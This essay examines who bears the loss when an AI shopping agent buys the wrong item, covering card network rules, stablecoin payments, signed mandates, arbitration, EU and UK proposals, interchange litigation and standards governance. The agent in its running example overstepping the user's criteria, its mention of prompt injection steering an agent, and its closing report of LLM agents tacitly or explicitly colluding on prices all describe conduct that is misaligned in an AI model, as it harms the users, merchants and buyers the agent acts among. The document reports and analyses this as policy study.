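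Lawyers disagree about how settled the question is. Goodwin considers disputes between users and banks largely settled in the banks' favour. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) cites a law firm's analysis and a Consumer Bankers Association paper that both treat the question as unresolved. Chargeflow found no CFPB guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. Goodwin's prediction seems safer, since the bank wins whether the agent counts as a tool or the provider counts as a person. Even if the bank wins, neither regulation determines whether the agent provider must compensate the woman, and Goodwin thinks most of the risk lies there.

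### Visa's rules for agent purchases

Visa has gone further than Mastercard in writing agents into its rulebook. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates the framework to 18 April 2026. The rules are now section 4.1.23 of the rulebook's 24 October edition. They apply to what Visa calls an agentic payment provider, the platform through which a user's agent pays. According to Goodwin, the platform must register with Visa. Chargeflow summarises the main requirements.

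- The provider must verify the cardholder's identity and get her consent before it stores her card or acts on her payment instructions, and the instructions must have an expiry date.
- The agent may use only criteria that the cardholder defined. It must pay with the token created for it and pass her details to the merchant.
- The order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days after the processing date.
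- Consent to repeated purchases lasts until the cardholder changes or cancels it, or until it expires.
- The cardholder is responsible for any actions the provider takes.
- Visa may disqualify a provider.

The agent ignored the woman's criteria when it bought the filter, so its provider broke the rules, but she is still responsible for the purchase. *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter from the technology company TinyFish, quotes Visa as treating such a purchase "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Visa could disqualify the provider, which might protect the provider's other customers but would not return her $80.

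She has no contract with Visa, so the rule can bind her only through somebody else. TinyFish says Visa requires cardholders to acknowledge responsibility, which suggests that she accepts the rule when she sets up the agent. The acknowledgment can't remove her rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which makes such waivers ineffective. But if the law treats the purchase as authorised, she has no right to a refund from the bank.

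Visa did not add a separate procedure for disputes about agents. TinyFish found no reason code for agent errors in Visa's or Mastercard's public dispute guides. The woman's bank would have to choose among existing grounds, and none fits well, because nobody stole her card and the filter matched the shop's description. The shop could cite the responsibility rule in its defence, although Chargeflow points out that the ordinary dispute rules still apply.

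The 120-day period may also be too short. It matches the time a Visa cardholder usually has to dispute a purchase, but the shop responds after the dispute is filed. If the woman complains on day 115, the confirmation could disappear while the shop is still preparing its evidence. Chargeflow advises merchants to keep their own copies.

### What Mastercard leaves unsaid

Mastercard had not added agents to its public transaction rules when FBT Gibbons compared the two networks in 2026. It handled them through Agent Pay, a programme in which registered agents pay with tokens. On 30 September, Mastercard expanded the programme with a framework covering identity, intent and controls. It also began testing a score in the United States that estimates the likelihood that an agent started a payment. In its published guidance, Mastercard asks for clear user intent, secure credentials and an agent that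 others can verify, but Chargeflow found nothing there about who is liable for a mistake.

A dispute over the filter would therefore depend on older rules, which FBT Gibbons thinks fit badly. Card networks distinguish between payments the cardholder starts and payments the merchant starts later under an earlier agreement, such as a monthly subscription. Suppose the woman had told the agent to wait until the price of the model 200 fell below $40, and it had bought the wrong filter two weeks later. She would not have been at the checkout to confirm the payment. The shop could not have treated it as one of its own later charges either, because she had never bought anything there.

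When a customer pays online, the card issuer may run a check called 3-D Secure, which can use up to 150 pieces of data about the device and the customer's behaviour. An agent in a data centre has no typing rhythm and an unusual network address, so the issuer may ask for a one-time code sent to the cardholder's phone. The agent can't receive the code, so the payment fails. A successful check normally moves the loss from a later fraud claim to the issuer, but if the shop skips the check to make the sale, the shop usually bears that loss.

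### American Express offers to cover the error

In April 2026 an American Express executive told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that the company would back both the cardholder and the merchant if the agent had made a mistake and they had not. American Express often acts as network, issuer and acquirer in the same purchase, so it can offer this without first persuading thousands of banks to share the cost.

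The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* cover purchases that depart from what the cardholder approved. The agent must be registered with American Express and must have sent the company the cardholder's authenticated instructions. Where possible, the cardholder must first start a return with the merchant. Coverage includes the full price and other reasonable charges that the error caused. If a shop took back an item but kept a $12 restocking fee, the cardholder could presumably claim the $12.

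Her instruction suits this scheme well because anyone can check the model number and the price. A request for the "best" filter might not qualify, since American Express may refuse claims that depend on subjective or unverifiable wishes. In spring 2026 the company still described the cover as a future benefit, limited to credit cards it issues in the United States. The cover goes beyond what Regulation Z requires, but cardholders would be relying on a company's promise, and American Express reserved the right to change the terms at any time.

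Nilson Report's *Amex to Protect Cardholders Against AI Agent Errors* points out that cardholders still had to approve most agent purchases before payment, which makes claims easier to reject. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, also has users approve each payment, with a check such as a face scan. If the woman had seen the model 220 at $80 on a screen and approved it, she would find it hard to blame the agent alone.

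### Paying with stablecoins

Some agents can pay without a card. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, designed a protocol called x402 for payments in stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The protocol uses the web error code 402, "Payment Required", which had gone almost unused for decades.

1. The agent asks the shop's server for the filter.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price and the address to pay.
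3. The agent signs a payment of $80 from the woman's wallet and sends it with a new request.
4. The shop, or a service it uses, checks the signature and has the payment recorded on a blockchain.
5. The server confirms the order.

The payment is then final. There is no card issuer to complain to, and the protocol includes no chargeback. The shop can choose to refund $80, and she can sue it if it delivered faulty goods, but here it delivered what the agent ordered. Companies that issue stablecoins can often freeze them, though FBT Gibbons says most do so only at the request of a court or the police. The GENIUS Act, which became American law in July 2025, requires issuers to hold reserves and redeem their coins, but it did not create a dispute procedure for shoppers.

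FBT Gibbons argues that Regulation E does not apply to these payments. That may be too strong, because in *Rider v. Uphold* (2023) a federal judge in New York allowed a claim over stolen cryptocurrency to go ahead under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. But whether Regulation E applies makes little difference to the filter, because the woman would still face the same rule about people who exceed their authority. Compared with paying by debit card, she mainly loses the chargeback that card networks chose to offer and a bank that could start one for her.

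Developers could add some protection on top of x402, for example by having a third party hold the money until the buyer accepts delivery. Someone would then have to settle disputes between buyer and seller, and charge for it. Much of the appeal of x402 is that it avoids that cost on very small automatic payments.

### What a signed mandate proves

The price error is easy to prevent. If the woman's payment token had carried a $40 limit, the $80 payment would have failed. The protocol that Stripe and OpenAI developed ties a payment token to one merchant and one basket total. These limits work because a computer only has to compare two numbers. They are less useful for catching a wrong model number, which an ordinary payment request may not contain.

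Mandates are meant to fill that gap. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, and gave it to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026. In the version FBT Gibbons describes, one mandate records what the user wants and another records the basket. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, links the user's identity, her instructions and the agent's action in a record that reveals tampering. The record can show each party only the parts that party needs. This protects the user, because a shop that could see her $40 maximum might raise a $30 price to $39.

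A digital signature shows that whoever controlled a key approved a text, and that nobody has changed the text since. This makes mandates useful against prompt injection, an attack in which hidden text on a web page makes a model follow someone else's instructions. If the shop's page caused the agent to buy the more expensive filter, the purchase would not match the signed instruction.

The software usually has to turn the user's request into a mandate for her to sign, and an error at that step becomes part of the signed record.

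| What the woman signed | What the agent bought | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Model 200, at most $40 | Model 220 for $80 | The agent broke both limits |
| A refrigerator filter, at most $100 | Model 220 for $80 | The purchase was within the limits |
| A basket with model 220 for $80 | Model 220 for $80 | She approved this purchase |

Suppose she asked aloud for the model 200, the software wrote the broader instruction in the second row, and she approved it with a quick face scan. The mandate would be genuine, but it would be evidence against her even though the software made the mistake. To prove that the agent misread her, she would need a record of her original words. The provider probably has one, but it is also the company she is blaming.

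Even a perfect copy of her request may not settle the dispute. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight within every limit the user set, but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. No mandate can list every condition a sensible person would take for granted. TinyFish wants dispute files to include how the agent interpreted its limits and why it chose one option over another. That record would help, although the model's stated reason may not be the real one. Someone would still have to judge whether the choice was reasonable, much as arbitrators in the diamond and cotton trades judged whether a dealer had behaved properly.

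### Taking the provider to arbitration

If the bank and the shop both refuse to pay, the woman is left with a claim against the agent provider. Goodwin expects these cases to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Visa's rules don't protect a provider from such a claim, even if it has followed all of them.

The provider's own terms may decide who pays. Consumer software companies in the United States often require arbitration and limit their liability. At the end of 2024, for example, OpenAI's terms capped its liability at the greater of $100 and the fees the user had paid in the previous twelve months. That would cover an $80 filter bought by mistake but not a wrongly booked holiday. Few people will go through arbitration for $80, so a provider might make the same mistake thousands of times without ever having to defend it.

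Arbitration depends on consent, which becomes uncertain when software accepts the terms. The woman probably agreed to her provider's arbitration clause when she opened her account. But the agent may have ticked a box at the shop's checkout and accepted another clause that she never saw. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, automated systems can form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. She may therefore be bound by the sale, but it is less clear whether she has also given up her right to go to court.

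American courts usually ask whether a consumer had reasonable notice of an arbitration clause. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to enforce one because people could download the software without scrolling down to the terms. When an agent acts for a customer, the terms may be displayed to the agent without the customer ever seeing them. The American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers arbitrations, has had a similar notice standard since 1998. Its Consumer Due Process Protocol calls for "clear and adequate notice" of the clause and its consequences, and it preserves the consumer's right to go to small claims court.

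A shop could argue that telling the agent counts as telling the woman, because the law generally treats what a human agent learns on the job as known to the principal. But courts developed that rule for people, who have a duty to pass on relevant information. If a judge rejects the argument, the shop can't force her into arbitration, and an award against her would also be hard to enforce abroad under the New York Convention. Goodwin advises merchants to have their terms shown to the user before the agent buys, but acknowledges that making users read and approve each shop's terms would make agents less attractive.

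### Four places to put the loss

The argument for making the user pay is that she chose the agent and benefits from it. The shop and the bank can't know what she wanted, and both relied on an order that came with her credentials. If users could cancel any purchase they regretted, some would blame the agent for their own changes of mind. Visa's rule follows this reasoning. The argument's weakness is that the user can do little to prevent the agent's errors. She can set a spending limit, but she can't test or repair the model.

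The provider can do both. It also sees mistakes across many customers, while each customer sees only her own. Suppose an agent gets one order in fifty wrong and the average loss after returns is $20, so errors cost 40 cents per order. A better check of product numbers costs 10 cents per order and prevents half the errors, which saves 20 cents. The check is worth having, but a provider that doesn't pay for errors spends 10 cents and saves nothing unless the errors drive customers away. If it has to pay for them, it saves a net 10 cents per order.

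Providers can object that they would also have to pay when a user's instructions were vague. A user who can always recover the money has less reason to specify the model. Providers might respond by asking for approval at every step, which would leave the agent saving its user very little time. Small providers might also be unable to pay. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents, but Chargeflow reports that he also warned companies against using agents to escape blame.

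Merchants already bear much of the loss, because a chargeback takes the money from them first. There is good reason to make a shop pay when its own page caused the error, for example by listing the model 220 as a replacement for the 200. A shop also knows its stock and decides whether to accept returns. But our shop made no mistake, and every dispute it loses to a customer like this one can count towards Visa's limits. Goodwin notes that large merchants can use contracts to pass the risk to the agent platform, while smaller ones are less likely to have the bargaining power. Shops that expect to pay for agents' mistakes may block agents.

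Banks can spread losses over millions of payments and already have staff who handle disputes. They can also refuse to let customers use their cards with unreliable agents. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, has asked the CFPB to update Regulation E so that people who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected. The objection to making banks pay is that a bank usually sees the merchant and the amount but not the product, so it could not have noticed the wrong filter. If banks always had to pay, they might ban agents altogether, which Goodwin notes they are free to do.

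These answers are easier to reconcile if the party that pays the refund can differ from the one that bears the final loss. The bank could refund the woman quickly, then recover the money from the agent provider if the purchase broke a limit she had clearly set. Card networks already recover losses from shops this way, through the acquirer. Visa requires agent providers to register, which gives it at least the start of a way to charge them too. Users would still bear losses caused by their own vague requests, and shops would bear those caused by false descriptions. Cases like the one-hour connection would remain difficult under any of these rules.

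### Proposals in Brussels and London

Article 26 of the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would set rules for agents that make contracts for consumers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, so the text may change a good deal.

As Chargeflow describes the article, a consumer would choose one of three settings when she first uses an agent, and could change it at any time. The agent could ask her to confirm every contract, ask only when a purchase meets criteria she has set, or buy within its instructions without asking. Before she confirmed a contract, the agent would have to show her the main information about it. If the woman had asked to confirm anything above $40, the agent could not lawfully have bought the $80 filter without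 her confirmation.

Under a stricter rule, a provider that earns money for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest with the merchant would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if she had chosen full autonomy. This would help when an agent picks a slightly more expensive television because the seller pays the agent's provider a commission. In large cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

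Article 26 leaves the validity of the contract to national law, and a fine on the provider would not by itself refund the customer. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, from the Brussels research centre CERRE, had asked policymakers to clarify when contracts made through agents are valid, and warned that consumers have little reason to trust agents while liability remains unclear. European law already offers a simpler remedy for the filter, because consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. The proposal would preserve their rights when an agent buys for them. The woman would probably get her $80 back and pay only the return postage. The right to withdraw does not cover a flight on a fixed date, or goods sealed for hygiene reasons once she has opened them.

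In Britain the argument is about consent to the payment. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised if the payer consented in the way she and her payment provider had agreed. If she did not, the provider usually bears the loss unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A user could argue that she consented only to a payment below a certain limit. Her bank would reply that it had agreed to accept the agent's token and that the agent had used it correctly.

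On 14 July 2026, the Treasury opened a consultation on whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need to change for agent payments. The consultation closed on 6 October, and Chargeflow found no published response by 16 November.

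## Who writes the rules and who can contest them

The British Treasury asked for comments before deciding whether to change the law on agent payments. Visa made cardholders responsible for what their agents buy without needing any cardholder's vote. A rule like that may work well, but it is legitimate only if the people it binds have good reason to accept it even when it costs them money.

Defenders of private rules have a reasonable case. A card network deals with fraud every day and knows more about it than a legislature does. If it writes bad rules, people use cards less and its own income falls. A network can also write rules quickly. Visa had rules for agents in April 2026, seven months before the European Commission proposed Article 26. And an association that treats its members badly may lose them to another one.

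Critics reply that leaving is a threat only when members have somewhere to go. Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), pointed out that people unhappy with an organisation can leave or complain, and that complaints carry more weight when the organisation thinks people might leave. A shop that stops accepting Visa loses customers who carry Visa cards, so Visa has little reason to act on its complaints, and shoppers are not members of the network at all.

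### Twenty-one years over one fee

When a customer pays by credit card, the shop's bank pays the cardholder's bank an interchange fee and recovers it from the shop. Visa and Mastercard set the default rate, though they don't receive the fee. In the United States the rate averaged 2.36% in 2025, according to a merchants' lobby group cited in BNN Bloomberg's *Visa, Mastercard US$38 billion swipe fee settlement wins U.S. judge’s approval* (2026). Total fees rose from $25.6 billion in 2009 to $118.8 billion in 2025, though much of that increase must reflect growth in card spending.

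In 2005 American merchants sued the two networks and a number of banks, alleging a conspiracy to inflate the fee. Troutman's *When Classes Collide* explains that the merchants also challenged two kinds of rule that made the fee hard to resist. The "honor all cards" rule required a shop that took any of a network's credit cards to take all of them. Anti-steering rules limited how a shop could encourage customers to pay in a cheaper way. A bank could therefore issue a premium card with a high fee and spend part of the fee on air miles for the customer, knowing that shops would have to accept the card.

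A card network that writes bad rules may not lose members, because some can leave more easily than others. A bank can move its cards from Visa to Mastercard and has reason to prefer whichever pays it more. Few banks switch, but a large one can use the possibility to bargain. A shop that accepts both networks can't drop the more expensive one without turning customers away. Competition between the networks can therefore push up the fee shops pay.

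The first settlement, for $7.25 billion, divided merchants into two groups. Fortune (2016) reported that those who had taken cards between January 2004 and November 2012 would share the money. Merchants who took cards after that would get changes to the rules, mainly more freedom to add surcharges. The second group could not opt out, even if their businesses did not yet exist, according to ABA Journal's *2nd Circuit tosses $7.25B swipe-fee settlement; concurring judge calls it a 'confiscation'*.

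The settlement required the networks to keep the new surcharge rules only until July 2021. In return, merchants would have permanently given up the right to challenge the rules it left alone, including "honor all cards", as a judge quoted by Courthouse News pointed out. The settlement would have bound a bakery that opened in 2030, even though its owner had received nothing and had no part in negotiating it. A federal appeals court threw it out in 2016 because nobody had properly represented the merchants who would get no money.

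The case then split into one about past fees and one about future rules. In the case about past fees, the networks agreed to pay about $5.5 billion. According to *Visa-mastercard payouts inch forward* (Dautner, 2026), merchants had received $418.9 million by 30 June 2026, and $5.17 billion was still in escrow. For roughly 13,000 tax numbers, more than one firm was claiming the recorded sales.

In 2024, a judge rejected a $30 billion deal on future card fees as too small. A revised deal, which the networks announced in November 2025, would cut the average fee by 0.1 percentage point for five years and cap the rate on standard consumer cards at 1.25% for eight years. A shop that takes $1 million a year in credit card payments at the average rate pays $23,600 in fees, and the cut would save it $1,000 a year.

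The larger change would let shops refuse premium or commercial cards and still take standard ones. Economists working for the merchants estimated that the lower fees would save $38 billion through 2031. They said the deal could eventually save more than $200 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Visa, Mastercard to Cut Fees, Let Retailers Reject Certain Cards* (2025). Much of the difference would presumably have to come from shops refusing expensive cards, or threatening to.

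Judge Brian Cogan gave preliminary approval to the settlement in June 2026. Payments Dive reports that he called merchants' new freedom to refuse cards "arguably, the central relief" and warned that the merchants might lose at trial. They would have to show that the rules had harmed competition across the whole market, so proof that they had paid too much might not be enough.

Many large retailers still objected to the settlement. Radar Digital's *Visa and Mastercard back US$ 38 billion settlement* reports more than a thousand objections, including Walmart's. Premium cards are so popular that few shops would dare refuse them, and the deal would not let a shop refuse a particular bank's cards. At an earlier hearing, a lawyer for two retail associations said merchants would rather risk losing at trial than accept these terms, according to PYMNTS's *Retailers Object to $200 Billion Visa-Mastercard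 Swipe Fee Settlement*.

A good argument for making shops accept every bank's cards is that a small bank in Ohio might otherwise have to persuade shops across the country to take its card. Without the rule, Walmart could bargain with the big banks one by one, but a corner shop could not, so the 12 million merchants in the case don't all want the same thing. A lawsuit gives them some influence over the rules, but someone still has to decide who represents them.

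Cogan held a hearing on final approval on 16 November 2026 and ended it without a ruling. A trial could follow in 2027 if he refuses approval, and at least one trade association has promised to appeal if he grants it. The networks did offer to relax the rule merchants most disliked, but only after merchants had spent two decades in court. Visa, by contrast, announced in advance that it would lower the level of disputes it allows merchants, and then did so.

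### Visa's debit contracts

The US Justice Department sued Visa in September 2024, alleging an illegal monopoly over debit cards. It alleges that Visa carries about 60% of American debit payments and 65% of those made online, according to the judge's summary in *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (Koeltl, 2025). Since 2011, every American debit card has had to work on at least two unrelated networks so that shops can choose the cheaper one. The government says Visa's contracts discourage shops from doing so.

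A simplified example shows how a discount can do this. Suppose a shop takes 100 debit payments, and Visa is the only network available for 60 of them. Visa charges 10 cents a payment, or 7 cents if the shop sends it all 100. Sending them all to Visa costs $7. If the shop sends the other 40 to a rival, it pays Visa $6 for the 60 it can't move, so the rival has to charge less than $1 in total to win the 40. That is less than 2.5 cents a payment, compared with Visa's discounted price of 7 cents.

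The complaint also alleges that Visa bears no financial risk from debit fraud, because the loss falls on the merchant or the issuer. If so, the claim that rule-makers carry the losses is weaker than it was when banks owned the network and wrote rules about their own losses. Visa earns a fee on each payment, however, so it would still lose revenue if fraud drove people away from cards.

Visa denies running a monopoly and says its conduct had legitimate business reasons and helped competition. Koeltl's 2025 ruling decided only that the case could go ahead. As of August 2026 the two sides had until 29 January 2027 to gather evidence, and Payments Dive expected a trial in 2028. Merchants and cardholders have brought similar claims, but Bloomberg Law's *Visa Escapes Federal Damages Claims From Cardholders, Merchants* (2025) reports that, under federal law, Koeltl allowed them to seek only an order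 changing Visa's conduct, not damages. Some challenges fail outright. In September 2026 a Washington judge dismissed a long-running class action over the networks' rules on cash machine fees, according to Law360's *Visa, Mastercard Get ATM Fee Antitrust Case Tossed*.

### A brand rule and the games on Steam

Card rules can also affect what people can buy. On 11 July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against pornography, published a letter asking Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others to stop handling payments for platforms that sold games about rape, incest and child sexual abuse. Four days later Steam, Valve's large PC games store, banned "certain kinds of adult content", as 404 Media reported. On 23 July itch.io, a store popular with independent developers, removed every game marked as adult from its search pages. It soon restored the free ones, but its payment company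 Stripe had stopped handling sales of adult content.

Valve told 404 Media it complied because losing payment methods would have prevented customers from buying its other games. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. According to PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down*, Valve replied that payment processors had cited Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7. That rule forbids illegal transactions and any that Mastercard thinks, "in the sole discretion of the Corporation", may damage its goodwill.

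Both companies may be telling the truth. An acquirer can be penalized for allowing something Mastercard later finds offensive, but not for refusing something Mastercard would have accepted. The acquirer is therefore safer applying the rule more strictly than Mastercard would, and this can happen without Mastercard ever looking at a game. Holding each party responsible for the next works fairly well for fraud, because chargebacks can be counted, but badly for a standard as vague as damage to a brand.

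It also left developers with nobody to appeal to. A developer contracts with the store, which contracts with a payment processor, which deals with Mastercard through an acquirer. Valve said that Mastercard would not speak to it directly, and a solo developer was far less likely to get a hearing. Engadget's *Itch.io starts reindexing free NSFW content* reports that the vague new rules harmed some developers unfairly.

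Mastercard can fairly argue that a company should not have to lend its name to scenes of sexual abuse. Few people would defend the examples in its rule, which include sexual exploitation of a minor. But itch.io hid thousands of games in response to a letter complaining about certain themes, and most of their makers had done nothing the letter described.

The US government has since put some pressure on the networks. On 26 March 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sent warning letters to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe about refusing service because of customers' political or religious views. The letters rely on a ban on unfair or deceptive practices (Holland & Knight, 2026). MLex reported that a refusal could lead to an investigation if it contradicts the company's own terms or a customer's reasonable expectations.

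The letter to Mastercard also warned it not to tolerate unlawful refusals by its member banks. PC Gamer's *Remember when Mastercard pressured Steam to remove a bunch of NSFW games?* compares such refusals to what happened to Steam. But adult games are not a political or religious view. It is also hard to show that a refusal contradicts Mastercard's terms when they give it sole discretion. It would be easier to hold a company to precise rules.

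### Private regulation by contract

FBT Gibbons argues that the terms large platforms set for merchants and developers amount to private regulation. The platform writes the contract without negotiation and can change it at any time. A small merchant that has built its business around Amazon's software for sellers can't easily leave. American contract law offers less protection against one-sided terms when both parties are businesses, generally on the assumption that businesses are sophisticated and can walk away. In 2023 Twitter and Reddit changed their terms for access by outside software, and some companies that depended on that access lost their business. In 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms to restrict AI providers.

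When a shopping agent makes a purchase, several of these contracts may apply and contradict one another. For example, the user's contract with her agent provider may allow automated buying while the shop's terms allow only purchases by people. Each company can enforce its own terms, and no single judge decides which should prevail.

Defenders say that a platform is private property and its owner may set conditions for using it. That argument is strong when there are many platforms to choose from, but weaker when a business has no realistic alternative. FBT Gibbons thinks "regulation" is the more accurate word in that case. Calling the terms regulation doesn't make them illegitimate, since plenty of regulation is sensible, but it does suggest that a platform should offer some of what people expect from a regulator, such as notice, reasons and a way to complain.

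The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation, which took effect in 2020, limits how online marketplaces can change and enforce their terms. A marketplace must normally give its business users at least fifteen days' notice of new terms, or the change is void. It must give reasons when it suspends a seller and thirty days' notice before ending the contract completely. All but the smallest platforms must also have an internal system for handling complaints. The United States has no general law like it.

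The European rules might have entitled a game developer to an explanation from the store, but not to one from Mastercard, because they do not cover online payment services. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation, arguing that newer laws cover much of the same ground.

### Who can afford to attend the IETF

The IETF has no members and charges no dues. Its money comes mainly from the Internet Society, a non-profit that earns most of its income from the .org domain, and from sponsors and meeting fees.

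Taking part in the IETF requires money and, above all, time. It meets three times a year, usually on different continents, and registration costs several hundred dollars each time, though remote participants pay less and can ask for a waiver. Flying to every meeting could easily cost $10,000 a year, and participants also need weeks of free time to read drafts and answer email. Employers, often network equipment makers or large internet companies, therefore pay for most regular participants. Engineers take part as individuals, but they are unlikely to argue for long against their employers.

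The IETF limits what companies can do with this advantage. The committee that chooses its leaders has ten voting members, drawn at random from regular participants who volunteer, and no more than two may have the same main employer. The IETF also makes decisions by rough consensus, which makes it less useful to have many people on one side.

A wealthy industry can lose a dispute over an internet standard and still take its request to another standards body. In 2016, a representative of large American financial firms asked the IETF group designing TLS 1.3, the encryption that protects most web traffic, to keep an older method of exchanging keys. Banks used that method to inspect traffic inside their own networks. The group had dropped it because anyone who later stole a server's key could decrypt old recordings of traffic, and it refused to bring the method back. In 2018 ETSI, a European standards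 body with paying members, published a variant of TLS 1.3 that did roughly what the banks wanted.

Appeals at the IETF can make its leaders explain a decision in public or reconsider it, but they are less useful to people who never knew about the draft. The Internet Architecture Board admitted this in *The Internet is for End Users* (2020), written by Mark Nottingham, who later co-chaired the AI preferences group. The document asks the IETF to favour end users when their interests conflict with other people's, and to seek out groups that can speak for them, because most users will never take part.

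### Who votes on the rules for agents

The bodies writing payment rules for agents are mostly less open than the IETF. Six card networks own EMVCo: American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa. Other companies can pay to become associates, which lets them see work early and give advice, but the owners make the decisions. EMVCo invited comments when it published its draft framework for agent payments in September 2026, but its owners could adopt the draft unchanged even if many merchants objected. At the IETF, a chair has to show that the group has dealt with each objection.

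The FIDO Alliance, which took over Google's Agent Payments Protocol, has a much wider membership, including banks, phone makers and governments. Companies that pay for a higher level of membership get more say. The board, which has long included Google, Microsoft, Visa and Mastercard, approves specifications.

Members who pay dues to the Linux Foundation gain more influence over budgets than over the text of the protocols. Anyone can publicly propose a change to MCP without becoming a member. Under governance rules adopted in 2025, MCP's maintainers serve as individuals and no company has a reserved seat, but the lead maintainers can veto any decision. A2A started at the foundation with a steering committee of eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Salesforce.

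The newest group is the Agentic Payments Alliance, which Visa, Mastercard, the stablecoin company Rain and about two dozen other firms formed in August 2026. According to *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* (Adams, 2026), it aims to standardise how agents are authorised to pay and other ways of managing risk. Late in the year, it was still unclear how the alliance would admit members, count votes or handle complaints.

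| Body | Who may take part | Who decides | What the public can see | How to contest a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Anyone | Chairs judge rough consensus; steering group approves | Drafts, debates and minutes | Anyone can appeal, up to the Internet Architecture Board |
| EMVCo | Paying associates; anyone could comment on the agent draft | Six card networks | Agent draft and most final specifications | Comments, with no open appeal like the IETF's |
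| FIDO Alliance | Paying members | Working groups, then the board | Final specifications and some drafts | Mainly through membership |
| MCP | Anyone can propose changes | Maintainers, with a veto for the lead maintainers | Proposals and specification | Ask the maintainers to reconsider, or copy the project |
| A2A | Anyone can propose changes | Steering committee of companies | Proposals and specification | Ask the committee to reconsider, or copy the project |
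| Agentic Payments Alliance | Founding firms; wider terms unclear | Unclear | Its general aims | Unclear |

Having several bodies may not give people the choice that the banks had with ETSI, because a merchant who dislikes a rule at one is likely to find the same companies at the next. Visa and Mastercard co-own EMVCo, have sat on FIDO's board and helped to found the new alliance. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes the networks as competing to own the rules on who may authorise an agent to pay.

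Large AI companies are in a better position, because the networks need them. OpenAI or Google can favour one way of paying over another, much as a bank can choose between Visa and Mastercard. In *Inside agentic commerce*, Mastercard executives Reiskind, McWaters and Vale (2026) say the company is building its standards with partners that include the AI platforms. They describe merchants as businesses that the rules must "scale to". If the history of interchange is any guide, the rules will tend to favour the companies that can take their business elsewhere, and merchants and users will pay part of the cost.

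The open licences of MCP and A2A allow a company that loses an argument to copy the specification, change it and publish its own version. Card rules don't offer this option, so a group of shops that dislikes EMVCo's framework would have to build another card network. A company that publishes its own version of MCP or A2A would still have to persuade others to use it, which may be very hard once thousands of systems run on the original. But the maintainers know that a few large users could leave together if they were unhappy enough.

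## Can private rules protect people outside the deal

A merchant who dislikes a card network's rules can at least complain to its bank. People with no connection to the rules can still suffer from conduct the rules allow. Agents that a company never dealt with may damage its computers, and shoppers may pay more because sellers' agents have stopped competing.

Older private regimes did little for people outside the deal. The diamond club's arbitrators settled disputes between dealers, and a chargeback protects the cardholder, who is a party to the transaction. Some merchant groups made outsiders worse off. A group that can punish members for breaking contracts can also punish them for undercutting an agreed price, and Sheilagh Ogilvie argues in *Institutions and European Trade* (2011) that merchant guilds often kept out competitors and raised prices for their customers.

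### Why a network would leave out a useful check

Suppose an agent provider can save $50,000 a year by skipping a safety check. Without the check, its agents have a 2% chance each year of damaging a stranger's computer systems. The damage would cost the stranger $10 million, and the bad publicity would cost the network that admits these agents $1 million in lost business.

| Who | Average yearly effect of skipping the check |
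|---|---|
| The provider | Gains $50,000 |
| The network | Loses $20,000 (2% of $1 million) |
| Strangers | Lose $200,000 (2% of $10 million) |

The provider and the network are together $30,000 better off without the check, so a network that serves its members has no reason to require it. Once we include the losses to strangers, skipping the check causes a net loss of $170,000 a year. The strangers would gain by paying the provider $50,000 to run it, but nobody knows in advance whose systems the agents will damage, so nobody makes the offer.

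Networks sometimes act for outsiders when publicity makes the harm expensive for them, as the campaign against games on Steam showed. If publicity in this example cost the network $3 million, its expected loss would be $60,000 and it would want the check. But publicity depends on how shocking the harm is, and news outlets rarely report a slightly inflated price.

A court could change the provider's decision by making it pay for the damage. The provider would then expect to lose $200,000 a year by skipping a check that costs $50,000. This works only if the provider has the money. If its assets are worth $2 million, it can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $40,000 a year and it still saves money by skipping the check.

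### Agents that keep prices high

Language models can avoid price competition without being told to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents running on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms. The agents couldn't message one another but could see past prices. They settled on prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much higher the prices were.

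Agents that can communicate may explicitly agree on prices. Early in 2026 the testing company Andon Labs had several models run competing vending machines in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, proposed common prices to its competitors, and they agreed.

Buyers' agents could do the same to suppliers. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes hypothetical purchasing agents that agree never to pay more than a set amount. A company using such an agent could face an antitrust investigation and a separate dispute with its AI vendor over who should have prevented the agreement.

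American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices, but it generally allows a firm to watch its competitors and match their prices. Real firms that made the vending machine deal would break that law. The GPT-4 agents made no agreement, so their customers might have no claim even though they paid too much.

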